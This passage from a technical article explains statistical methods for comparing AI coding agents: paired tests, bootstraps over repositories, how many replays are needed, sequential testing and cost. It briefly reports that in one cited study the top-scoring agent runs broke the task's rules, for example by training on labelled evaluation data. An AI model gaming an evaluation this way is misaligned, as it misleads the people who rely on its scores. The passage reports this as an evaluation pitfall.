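Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two scores move together. If the arms work on separate random samples of tasks, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances. If they share tasks, a sample with many easy tasks raises both scores, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less.

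Let p_A and p_B be the chances that the arms solve a particular task in one attempt. As in the previous section, there are N tasks with R attempts each, and W_A and W_B are the averages of p(1 − p) for the two arms. For a claim about new tasks, the variance of the difference is

separate tasks: [Var(p_A) + Var(p_B)] / N + (W_A + W_B) / (N × R)

shared tasks: [Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)] / N + (W_A + W_B) / (N × R)

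The covariance term that Miller derives contains only the arms' chances of success, because luck in one arm's attempts is independent of luck in the other's. Pairing on tasks therefore cancels the difficulty the arms share but leaves all of the run-to-run noise.

If p varies equally for both arms and the correlation between p_A and p_B is r, pairing reduces the first term by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Pairing requires no extra runs when both arms have already run on the same tasks, so Miller recommends that technical reports give the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

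### A three-point gain on 100 tasks

Suppose arm A is the 100-task agent from the previous section, which fails 60 tasks every time, solves 10 every time, and solves each of the other 30 half the time. Arm B solves each of those 30 tasks 60% of the time and otherwise matches A. A's true score is 25% and B's is 28%, a gain of 3 points.

The variances of p are 0.1125 for A and 0.1296 for B, and the covariance is 0.1200. With unlimited attempts, only the task-sampling uncertainty of the difference remains:

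separate tasks: √((0.1125 + 0.1296) / 100) = 4.9 points

shared tasks: √((0.1125 + 0.1296 − 0.2400) / 100) = 0.5 points

With one attempt per task, the run-to-run noise is √((0.075 + 0.072) / 100) = 3.8 points in both designs. The total uncertainty combines the two sources.

| Attempts per task and arm | Two separate sets of 100 tasks, points | The same 100 tasks, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
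| 4 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 0.5 |

Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but with one attempt per task the standard deviation is still larger than the gain. Replays are much more useful here than for a single score, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is run-to-run noise. This helps explain why Wang found a large share of run-to-run noise in differences between models.

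The 0.5-point figure depends on B helping equally on all 30 uncertain tasks. If B instead solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average gain is still 3 points. But the task-sampling uncertainty on shared tasks rises to 1.7 points, because another sample could contain more of the tasks on which B does worse.

### The sign test for one attempt per task

The psychologist Quinn McNemar described a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact version to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it. For agents, the test works as follows:

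1. Each arm attempts every task once.
2. The evaluator sets aside the tasks that both arms solved and those that neither solved.
3. The evaluator counts how many of the remaining tasks each arm solved.
4. If the arms are equally good, each remaining task is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

Nguyen compared several configurations of the 31B Gemma agent with a public reference configuration on 70 tasks. The reference solved 37, while the best of the others, whose coder agent worked only through a command line, solved 44.

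| | Reference solved it | Reference failed |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent solved it | 34 | 10 |
| Command-line agent failed | 3 | 23 |

The two agents disagreed on 13 tasks. Thirteen coin tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences, and 286 + 78 + 13 + 1 = 378 of them contain 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads. The chance of at least 10 heads is therefore 4.6%. An equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.09. The 10-point difference on 70 tasks is not significant at the usual 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would have given a p-value of about 0.23.

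The one-sided p-value of 0.046 is below 5%, but an evaluator may use it only if they decided in advance to test one direction. Kübler and colleagues test one direction because they only want to know whether a model has got worse.

Even the sign test's p-value of 0.09 overstates the evidence. The two agents ran the same tasks in separate sessions, so their conditions were not matched. The test treats the 70 tasks as independent, but they came from only four repositories. Nguyen also compared five configurations with the reference, including the command-line agent, which was the last of several versions developed while looking at results on these tasks.

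The record contains no exact replay of either agent on these tasks, but Nguyen reran two command-line agents on different hardware without changing their files. The outcome changed on 6 of 34 tasks, or 18%. The outcomes of the two agents in the table differed on 13 of 70 tasks, or 19%. The 34 tasks were hand-picked, so the comparison is rough, but an unchanged agent's outcomes can evidently differ between runs about that often.

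### Only disagreements carry information

If two arms are equally good, the standard error of their difference is √(f/N), where f is the share of tasks on which they disagree and N is the number of tasks. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions at temperature 0, and 1.3% of the verdicts changed. Switching to different hardware or serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, changed up to 2.8%. Because disagreements were so rare and the question set so large, the researchers could detect a drop of only 0.3 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. The two Gemma agents disagreed on 19% of 70 tasks, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points.

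Tasks that both arms always solve or always fail cost money without affecting the test. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them beforehand. They ran a Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions, about half of the benchmark, included 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions. Removing tasks is riskier when testing a new agent design, which may solve tasks that the old agent never did.

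The evaluator must choose the tasks before seeing the comparison's results. In simulations of a decision rule for new agents, Nguyen removed the tasks with the worst results after the outcomes were known. Agents with no real improvement then passed 32% to 41% of the time, compared with less than 2% when all tasks stayed in.

### The sign-flip test for repeated attempts

When each arm makes several attempts per task, the evaluator subtracts the old arm's number of successes from the new arm's on each task. If the arms are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flip test adds up the observed differences and compares the total with the totals from every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to them.

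Suppose two arms each attempt eight tasks, with four attempts per task. They solve three tasks equally often. On the other five, the new arm's successes differ from the old arm's by +3, +2, +2, +1 and −1, for a total of +7. The sign-flip test uses all 2⁵ = 32 ways of assigning signs to these five differences. Three of them give a total of at least +7 and another three give at most −7, so the two-sided p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. With only one attempt per task, every nonzero difference is +1 or −1, and the sign-flip test becomes the sign test.

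Counting every attempt as a separate task is as misleading here as it was for single scores. Suppose each Gemma agent in the 70-task comparison had attempted each task four times and got the same result on that task every time. The disagreements would rise from 10 and 3 to 40 and 12, and a sign test on those counts would give a p-value of about 0.0001. The sign-flip test would still give 0.09, because it treats each task as one unit.

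The p-value of 0.0001 is misleadingly significant. The replays show that the seven-task lead on these 70 tasks was not due to chance in a single run, but the evidence about how the agents would compare on other tasks still comes from only 13 tasks.

### The bootstrap over clusters

The sign-flip test ignores clusters of related tasks. An evaluator can allow for them by treating each software repository as one unit. The simplest method is the cluster bootstrap:

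1. Draw repositories at random from those in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. Some repositories will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the arms on all tasks in the drawn repositories.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

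With only 15 or 20 repositories, the interval is often too narrow. Nguyen therefore used the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every repository but randomly flips the sign of all the task differences within it. After each round of flips, the program recalculates the average difference and divides it by its clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of rounds in which this ratio is at least as large as the observed one. The method resembles a sign-flip test on repositories instead of tasks.

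Nguyen ran a matched A/B comparison of the small E4B agent and a modified version of it, with both arms in the same block. Each agent made four attempts at each of 128 tasks from 19 repositories. The modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts and the baseline in 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. Counting only run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of the difference was 1.44 points. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations from zero, so the two agents very probably differ on these 128 tasks.

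The bootstrap over repositories gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had set beforehand. The modified agent scored higher in nine repositories and lower in six. Three repositories, with 27 of the tasks, accounted for about four fifths of the net gain. A different sample of repositories could therefore have shown a much smaller gain, or none.

The test can produce too many false positives when effects vary widely across repositories. Nguyen simulated changes that had no average effect but broke the agent in one fifth of the repositories. A decision rule built around the bootstrap, with a nominal error rate of 2.5%, approved about 8% of these changes. Nguyen also required gains in at least three repositories and a positive average gain after leaving out any single repository.

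### Five arms on 231 tasks

Nguyen's most careful experiment combines most of these methods. It asked whether small differences between a team's own setup and the competition's scoring system change the E4B agent's solve rate. The reference arm reproduced the competition's prompts, and each of the other four arms changed one detail:

- the label that tells the model that a piece of text came from a tool
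- summarising of long histories, which this arm switched off
- the model's earlier reasoning, which this arm removed from every request
- the template that turns the conversation into the model's input

Each of the five arms attempted 231 tasks from 15 repositories four times, for 4,620 attempts. For each task and repeat, the arms ran back to back in counterbalanced order on one model server. Nguyen registered the design, the analysis and a power simulation before the first attempt, and looked at the outcomes only after a fixed cut-off. A program checked all 75,606 requests that received a response and confirmed that each arm differed from the reference only in the intended way.

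The session stopped three times, and another program occupied part of the graphics processor's memory from about an hour in. Nguyen repeated the 24 interrupted attempts once each. The five arms took turns, so the slow periods affected all of them. If the arms had run one after another, the other program would have affected only some of them.

The reference arm solved 23.8% of its attempts. The main analysis was a two-sided sign-flip test on the tasks.

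| Change from the reference | Tasks solved less often / more often | Change in solve rate, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool label | 26 / 33 | −0.3 | −2.8 to +2.2 |
| No history summaries | 26 / 22 | +0.2 | −2.0 to +2.5 |
| Earlier reasoning removed | 34 / 20 | −2.1 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
| Different template | 25 / 30 | +0.8 | −1.4 to +2.9 |

More tasks improved than got worse in the tool-label arm, but its solve rate fell slightly because the losses were larger on average than the gains. A sign test would have missed this because it only counts better and worse tasks, but the sign-flip test takes the size of each difference into account.

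None of the four differences was significant. The lowest p-value was 0.11, for the arm without earlier reasoning. Testing four arms makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so Nguyen used Holm's correction, which multiplies the lowest of four p-values by four, giving 0.44. There were no significant differences in the analysis by repository either.

Wider intervals, designed to contain all four true differences at once in at least 95% of experiments, extend to a loss of 5.1 points from removing the earlier reasoning and a gain of 3.5 points from the different template. The experiment therefore rules out large effects but not the small ones developers often look for. In the simulations, the experiment detected a uniform loss of five points 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the assumptions.

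Even 4,620 attempts left this much uncertainty because few tasks were informative. All five arms failed 135 of the 231 tasks in every attempt and solved 13 in every attempt, so every difference between the arms came from the other 83.

A null result like this one doesn't prove that the arms are equal. To show that they are close enough, an evaluator should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a margin of five points, three of the four arms would have passed on the wider intervals, and the arm without earlier reasoning would have narrowly failed. None would have passed with a margin of three points. Nguyen set no margin and claims only that the experiment detected no difference.

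The arm without earlier reasoning also shows how a time limit can affect a comparison. Its attempts took 137 seconds on average, against 78 for the reference, and 11.5% of them ended unsolved at the five-minute limit, against 1.8% for the reference. When Nguyen treated such attempts as missing in both arms, the estimated loss shrank from 2.1 to 1.3 points. The larger figure is relevant to a competition with that limit, but a user without one might see a smaller loss.

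### Sharing the random draws

Matching on tasks and session doesn't remove the randomness in individual attempts, but evaluators can sometimes give both arms the same randomness. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

In the 100-task example, arm A solves each of the 30 uncertain tasks 50% of the time and arm B 60%. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decided both arms' attempts at a task, so that A succeeded if it was below 0.5 and B if it was below 0.6. The arms would disagree only 10% of the time, instead of 50% with independent numbers. If this worked perfectly on all 30 tasks, the run-to-run noise in the score difference would fall from 3.8 to 1.6 points with one attempt per task.

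*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Both models use the same random number for the same token at the same position, so they choose the same token if they assign the same probabilities. Sharing the numbers doesn't change how either model behaves on its own, so the expected difference in solve rates stays the same, but the variance of that difference falls by twice the covariance that the shared numbers create.

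On multiple-choice computer science questions, comparing two Llama models of different sizes to a given accuracy took 40% fewer samples with shared numbers. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. When the models were very different, the correlation was close to zero and sharing made almost no difference. As tested, the method requires both models to have the same token vocabulary.

These savings may not carry over to agents. The proofs cover single-token answers, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested mathematics problems and short programs, but not agents that use tools. Once two attempts diverge, usually within the first few dozen tokens, a shared random number applies to different choices in different contexts, so a number that improves the result in one arm may not improve it in the other.

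Bjarnason and colleagues found noise even at temperature 0, which supports this doubt. At that setting, two attempts by the same arm involve no random token draws, so they are matched more closely than two different arms sharing random numbers could be, yet their results still vary. A deterministic server would remove that noise, but a changed prompt would still alter the probabilities from the first token on. Sharing token draws therefore seems unlikely to help much in long agent tasks, though a direct test could show otherwise.

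Holding a model's randomness fixed may not be possible on a hosted service. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a study of planning agents, reports that its model provider's answers varied even with a fixed seed.

Randomness in the agent's environment is easier to share between attempts. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where tools sometimes failed, returned old data or refused requests for a while. Sakib tied each failure to an event, such as the second request for a particular customer's record, so two attempts get the same failure at that event even if they did different things before it. An ordinary seed would assign failures by their position in the sequence of tool calls, so one extra call would shift all the later failures.

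Sharing these failures removes the variance caused by the environment, but not the noise from the model's own choices. If differences between failure schedules cause a third of the variance in results, sharing a schedule reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts by the same arm by a third. Sakib used the method mainly in training, where it did not meet the registered criterion for faster learning, but also gave every arm the same failures in the final tests.

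When the two arms differ, the benefit of sharing seeds depends on whether the same failures affect both. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, makes this point with an economic simulation: shared seeds reduce the variance of the difference between the arms when they make both arms' results rise and fall together, and have no effect when the results are unrelated. If a seed that helps one arm tends to hurt the other, sharing it increases the variance.

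An evaluator who shares random draws between arms should still use many seeds. With only one, both arms would face the same random events, but the result might hold only for those events. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, gives every method the same list of seeds, which fix the hidden starting state and the errors in what the agent observes. The plan called for 300 seeds per environment, but the main comparison used 40, which made its confidence intervals wider.

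## How many replays a small gain needs

Even when two arms share their tasks, session and machine, luck in individual attempts still affects their scores. An evaluator can average it out by replaying both arms. The number of replays needed depends on the run-to-run standard deviation s and the true gain d that the evaluator wants to detect.

### The planning formula

Suppose each arm gets n runs over the same tasks. Each arm's average has a standard error of s/√n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed gain lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gain varies around the true gain d, and in 80% of experiments it exceeds d minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power if d equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

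runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8 runs per arm, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a one-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

| Run-to-run standard deviation, points | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
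|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 2.7 | 115 | 29 | 13 | 5 |
| 5.4 | 458 | 115 | 51 | 19 |

The first three rows use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The fourth row applies to the 100-task example, and the last applies to LiveMCPBench, where a language model does the grading.

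The smallest entries are too low, because the formula treats s as known. An evaluator who compares two runs with two others, and estimates s from those four scores, needs an observed gain of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Estimating s from the saved results of individual tasks largely avoids this problem. Error in s also makes the required number of runs uncertain. If ten runs give an estimate of 1.5 points, a two-point gain might need anywhere from 4 to 29 runs per arm.

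With one run per arm and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison detects a true two-point gain only about 16% of the time. It also exaggerates the gains it detects, since an observed difference must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. Three runs per arm raise the power to 37%.

The formula accounts only for run-to-run noise, so it applies only to whether the arms differ on the same tasks. A claim about new tasks also carries uncertainty from which tasks were sampled, and more replays of the same tasks can't reduce it.

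### Thirteen repeats for three points

In the 100-task example, arm B gains three points by solving the 30 uncertain tasks 60% of the time instead of 50%. With a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.7 points, the formula gives 13 repeats per task and arm, or 13 × 100 × 2 = 2,600 attempts.

Of those attempts, 1,820 go to tasks whose outcome never changes. Replaying only the 30 uncertain tasks would take 780 attempts and detect the gain just as well.

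But nobody knows beforehand which tasks are uncertain, and choosing them from the data under test biases the result. Suppose a developer runs arm A once and keeps the tasks it failed, since those leave room for improvement. A will have failed about 15 of the 30 uncertain tasks. If the developer then runs an exact copy of A on the failed tasks, it will solve seven or eight of those 15, which looks like a gain when compared with A's recorded failures.

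A separate pilot avoids this. The developer runs arm A five times on every task and keeps the tasks with mixed outcomes. Both arms then make new attempts at those tasks, and the comparison excludes the pilot results. The pilot takes 500 attempts and will miss about two of the 30 uncertain tasks. The pilot and main test together take about 1,300 attempts, half as many as the full design. Like any method that removes tasks, this one suits small edits better than new designs.

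### Fifty-two runs of each pairing

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) replayed agents enough times to show how comparisons based on few runs go wrong. They gave each agent a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent could run 40 experiments to improve the program, then submitted its best version. The researchers scored that version on a million flights that no agent had seen.

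The score was AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The starting code scored 0.7148.

In the main study, the researchers combined three agent programs (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). They ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, so the researchers left them out of the comparisons between pairings.

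The six average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing, which was 0.0107. To see what a small comparison would have shown, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on the same model two at a time, using every possible draw of three runs from each. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the draws, depending on which two were compared.

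They also calculated the runs needed to detect the differences they had observed, rounding the 15.7 in the planning formula to 16.

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six pairings | 0.0095 | about 20 |
| Larger and smaller GLM model, three agents together | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst agent on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst agent on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | about 66 |
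| Best and worst agent on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

Most of these counts are probably too low for a new experiment. The researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, and the widest observed gap tends to overstate the true one. They advise planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

A further 156 runs, planned in advance, compared the larger GLM model with the smaller one. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a gain 7.1 standard errors from zero, so there is little doubt that this configuration was better. Yet a developer who ran each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one win.

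A few attempts were much more useful for getting a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered a policy of running a pairing several times, rejecting the results that break the rules, and keeping the program that scores best on a labelled evaluation set. The median score on the unseen flights was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and 0.0136 higher with ten. The policy mostly protects against an unlucky run, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

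Three attempts are enough to choose a program because this only requires comparing finished programs, and the evaluation set ranked those almost exactly as the unseen flights did. Ranking two pairings requires estimating the full range of programs each might produce, and three runs provide little information about that range.

Runs have to be checked for rule-breaking before the best one is selected, because the seven highest scores in the main study all came from runs that broke the rules, such as those that trained on the labelled evaluation data. Some of the benefit of selecting the best run was also specific to the year of the data. On flights from the following year, the best of three attempts was only 0.0022 better than a single attempt.

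These results all come from one task with a continuous score, so the run counts don't transfer directly to coding benchmarks. But on those benchmarks too, the number of runs needed depends on the ratio of the score difference to the run-to-run standard deviation. A gap of 0.0053 AUC is half a standard deviation on this task, and so is a gap of 0.75 points for a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified.

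### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about new tasks can spend money on extra tasks instead of replays. In the version of the 100-task example where arm B does better on half of the uncertain tasks and worse on the other half, 1.7 points of uncertainty remain no matter how many times the evaluator runs both arms. Even with unlimited replays, the evaluator would detect the three-point gain only 42% of the time.

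The table divides the same 1,300 attempts per arm in three ways. It shows the standard deviation of the estimated gain for new tasks.

| Tasks × attempts per task | B helps equally on all uncertain tasks, points | B helps on half and hurts on half, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 13 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 325 × 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,300 × 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Run-to-run noise depends only on the total number of attempts, so it is the same in every row. Adding tasks reduces the remaining uncertainty, which matters a lot when the effect varies from task to task. If the supply of suitable tasks were unlimited, the evaluator should therefore run each one only once.

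They usually aren't free, because somebody has to write a problem, build a working environment and check the tests. Zhou and colleagues include this expense in a formula for the best number of attempts per task. Let c be the cost of preparing a task and g the cost of one attempt, so that N tasks with R attempts each cost N × (c + R × g). As before, B stands for the variance between tasks and W for the run-to-run noise. For a fixed budget, the variance of a score on new tasks is lowest at

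R* = √(W × c / (B × g))

In Zhou and colleagues' data, W was about 0.28 times B. At that ratio, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile when adding a new task takes more resources than about 3.5 attempts, and five attempts per task are optimal when it takes as much as about 88. Choosing the wrong number of attempts widens the confidence interval only slightly. Using five widens it by 1.3% if the ideal is 16, and by 9% if the ideal is 1.6. Zhou and colleagues think repetition is useful mainly because it makes it possible to estimate W and B, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs to do so.

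Their formula concerns the score of one arm. A comparison of two arms on the same tasks justifies more repeats, because run-to-run noise makes up more of its uncertainty. The same calculation applies if B becomes the variance of the true gain from task to task, W becomes the sum of the two arms' values, and each repeat costs two attempts:

R* = √((W_A + W_B) × c / (2 × B_gain × g))

Suppose a new task costs as much as ten attempts. The best number of attempts per task is then about 2.6 for estimating arm A's score alone. For estimating the difference between the arms, it is about 4.5 if B helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and about 19 if B helps equally on all the uncertain tasks. Developers seldom know before the experiment which case applies. Since choosing the wrong number does little harm, about five attempts per task, on as many tasks as the budget allows, is a reasonable compromise.

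### Stopping early

Replays usually arrive one at a time, so a developer can check the difference after every few runs and stop as soon as it becomes significant. This produces too many false positives, because a chance difference can cross the threshold at any check. If two arms are equal, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten it is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%. If the developer kept running replays and checking indefinitely, they would eventually find a significant difference between two identical agents.

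The simplest way to avoid extra false alarms is to fix the number of replays in advance and test once. A developer who wants to check the results earlier can apply a stricter threshold at each check. With five checks, requiring a p-value below 0.016 every time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, permits a look after every attempt. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts it to check whether a change has made an agent worse. In one example, the test has to decide whether an agent still completes a task 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%:

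1. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1. The ratio measures how much more probable the results are under the 80% hypothesis than under the 90% one.
2. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89. Each failure multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.10, or 2.
3. If the ratio reaches 18, the test reports a decline. If it drops to 0.105, the test reports no decline. Until then, the agent makes another attempt.

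Bhardwaj allows a 5% rate of false alarms and a 10% rate of missed declines, which sets the limits at 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 and 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105. The test would stop and report a decline after five straight failures at the start, or no decline after 20 straight successes.

Checking the ratio often doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm, because the limit of 18 already allows for repeated checks. If the agent still succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 18 is at most 1 in 18, or 5.6%, however long the test continues.

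Bhardwaj's equations give an average of about 54 attempts for this test whichever hypothesis is true, although the printed example gives 52 for one and 34 for the other. A conventional test of the same hypotheses needs about 102 attempts, so the sequential test saves nearly half. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% in experiments. That is possible for very reliable agents, because an agent that never fails finishes after 20 attempts.

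*AgentAssay* also states that without sequential testing, detecting a 10-point decline takes about 100 trials per scenario, but it doesn't name the pass rate behind this figure. Its formula, with 90% power, is

trials = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

where p is the pass rate. This gives 100 trials only if the agent passes 95% of the time. At 90% it gives 190, not the 109 in the paper's own example, and at 50% it gives 526. The figure of 100 is therefore far too low for a coding agent that solves about half of its tasks. Bhardwaj prices a check of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each at $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per trial. For an agent with a 50% pass rate, the same check would cost more than five times as much.

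Bhardwaj's sequential test compares one agent with a fixed target. To compare two arms, an evaluator can apply Wald's method to the tasks on which they disagree. In the original 100-task example, B wins 60% of the disagreements, while equal arms would each win half. Suppose the evaluator tests 60% against 50%, with 80% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring B. The test then takes about 122 disagreements on average if the gain is real and about 71 if there is no gain. Each pass over the 100 tasks produces about 15 disagreements, so the test takes roughly eight passes if the gain is real and five if there is none, compared with 13 in the fixed design. A single test can take much longer than average, so the evaluator should also set a maximum in advance.

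### When nine runs are part of the ten

Some evaluators justify their number of replays by showing that the score stabilizes as runs accumulate. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimpleAudit, a tool that compares the safety of language models. One model plays a user and probes the model under test, and another grades the conversation. The researchers convert the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

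They ran each configuration ten times, repeatedly drew smaller groups from those runs, and measured how far each group's average was from the average of all ten. For safety-trained models, the typical distance for one scenario fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that scores stabilize to within about one point and that ten runs are enough for the tool's intended comparisons.

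The nine-run averages are bound to be close to the ten-run average because they use nine of the same ten runs. Leaving out one run moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average. The typical distance with nine runs is therefore one ninth of the distance with one run, or 8.3 / 9, which is about 0.9. The nine-run averages would look nine times better than single runs however noisy the scores were, even if single runs typically missed by 40 points.

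Averaging nine independent runs reduces the typical error by a factor of only three (√9). Single runs lie slightly closer to the average of their own group than to the true average. With a correction for this, the typical error is about 8.7 points for one run and about 2.9 for the average of nine, which is three times the published figure. A fairer check would split ten existing runs into two groups of five, with no runs in common, and compare their averages.

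Whether ten runs are enough still depends on the size of the difference. Gautam and colleagues also tested two Norwegian-language models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, on a larger set of 36 scenarios. The standard deviations of a full run were 4.4 and 5.0 points. At that level of noise, ten runs per model are enough to reliably detect a difference of about six points, but a five-point difference needs 14 runs per model. The two models differed by only 1.4 points, which would take about 180 runs each. Gautam and colleagues rightly treat that difference as noise. Several of the gaps they rely on are larger, including one of 14.2 points, so the flawed stability check doesn't overturn their main comparisons.

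### What the replays cost

This many runs may be more than most teams can afford. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives recent prices for running SWE-bench Verified. With Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent program, the model charges were about $0.12 per task for Qwen-3.5 Plus and $0.64 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The table applies those prices to the run counts above.

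| Comparison | Attempts | Cost at $0.12 per attempt | Cost at $0.64 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-point gain in the 100-task example | 2,600 | about $300 | about $1,700 |
| 2-point gain on 500 tasks, 9 runs per arm | 9,000 | about $1,100 | about $5,800 |
| 1-point gain on 500 tasks, 36 runs per arm | 36,000 | about $4,300 | about $23,000 |

These sums exclude the machines that execute the agents' commands. A team that hosts its own model needs GPU time instead. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for 80 runs of their two locally hosted models, or about 44 GPU hours per run. Detecting a two-point gain with 18 such runs would take about 790 GPU hours.

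A company could easily afford the two-point test before adopting a new agent across its engineering staff, but the test makes less sense for a student checking a one-word change to a prompt. The price also varies widely between agents. On one hosted model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated $0.08 per run for pi and $1.86 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gap arose mainly because the service reused stored input for pi but hardly ever for Claude Code. In their main study, three attempts to get a better program cost about $2. Ranking the best and worst agents on GLM-5.3 Flash, with 113 runs of each, would cost about $116 at the same list prices.

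A team that can't pay for the necessary runs can make a smaller claim. Turning the planning formula around gives the smallest gain that a budget can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain ≈ 4 × s / √(runs per arm)

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest gain a comparison can reliably detect is about 6 points with one run per arm, 3.4 with three and 1.9 with ten. A team with three runs per arm can look for gains of three or four points, and report an interval if it finds less. Bhardwaj's software also allows for uncertainty, returning a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If an agent passes 45 of 50 trials, the interval for its pass rate is roughly 79% to 96%. This includes the required rate of, say, 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At 180 of 200, the whole interval is above 85% and the agent passes.

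Another option is to claim something that is easier to measure. Hu and colleagues tried to make coding agents cheaper, but could afford only one run of most modified agents. They ran each unmodified agent three times and assumed the modified versions were equally noisy. With written advice on avoiding wasted work, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost 42% less per task on 200 SWE-bench tasks, a much larger change than noise would explain. Its solve rate changed by half a point. If its scores are as noisy as those of a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, comparing three runs with one on 200 tasks can reliably detect only a change of nearly eight points or more in solve rate. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the cost fell than that the solve rate stayed the same.

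For long tasks, a smaller claim may be the only realistic choice. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time saved. Most agents ran once per task. Repeated runs of two agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, but these are rough estimates because each agent had only three runs. Timing the same finished programs again changed a score by about 1.5 points.

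OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2% and 47.2%. Even at the lower standard deviation, detecting a true two-point difference would take 25 runs per arm, or 1,600 attempts and up to 12,800 hours of agent time. Liu and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 67.4%, leads every agent from other developers by at least 18 points, but they don't claim to have ranked agents that are a few points apart.

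## Estimates assembled from separate hosted runs

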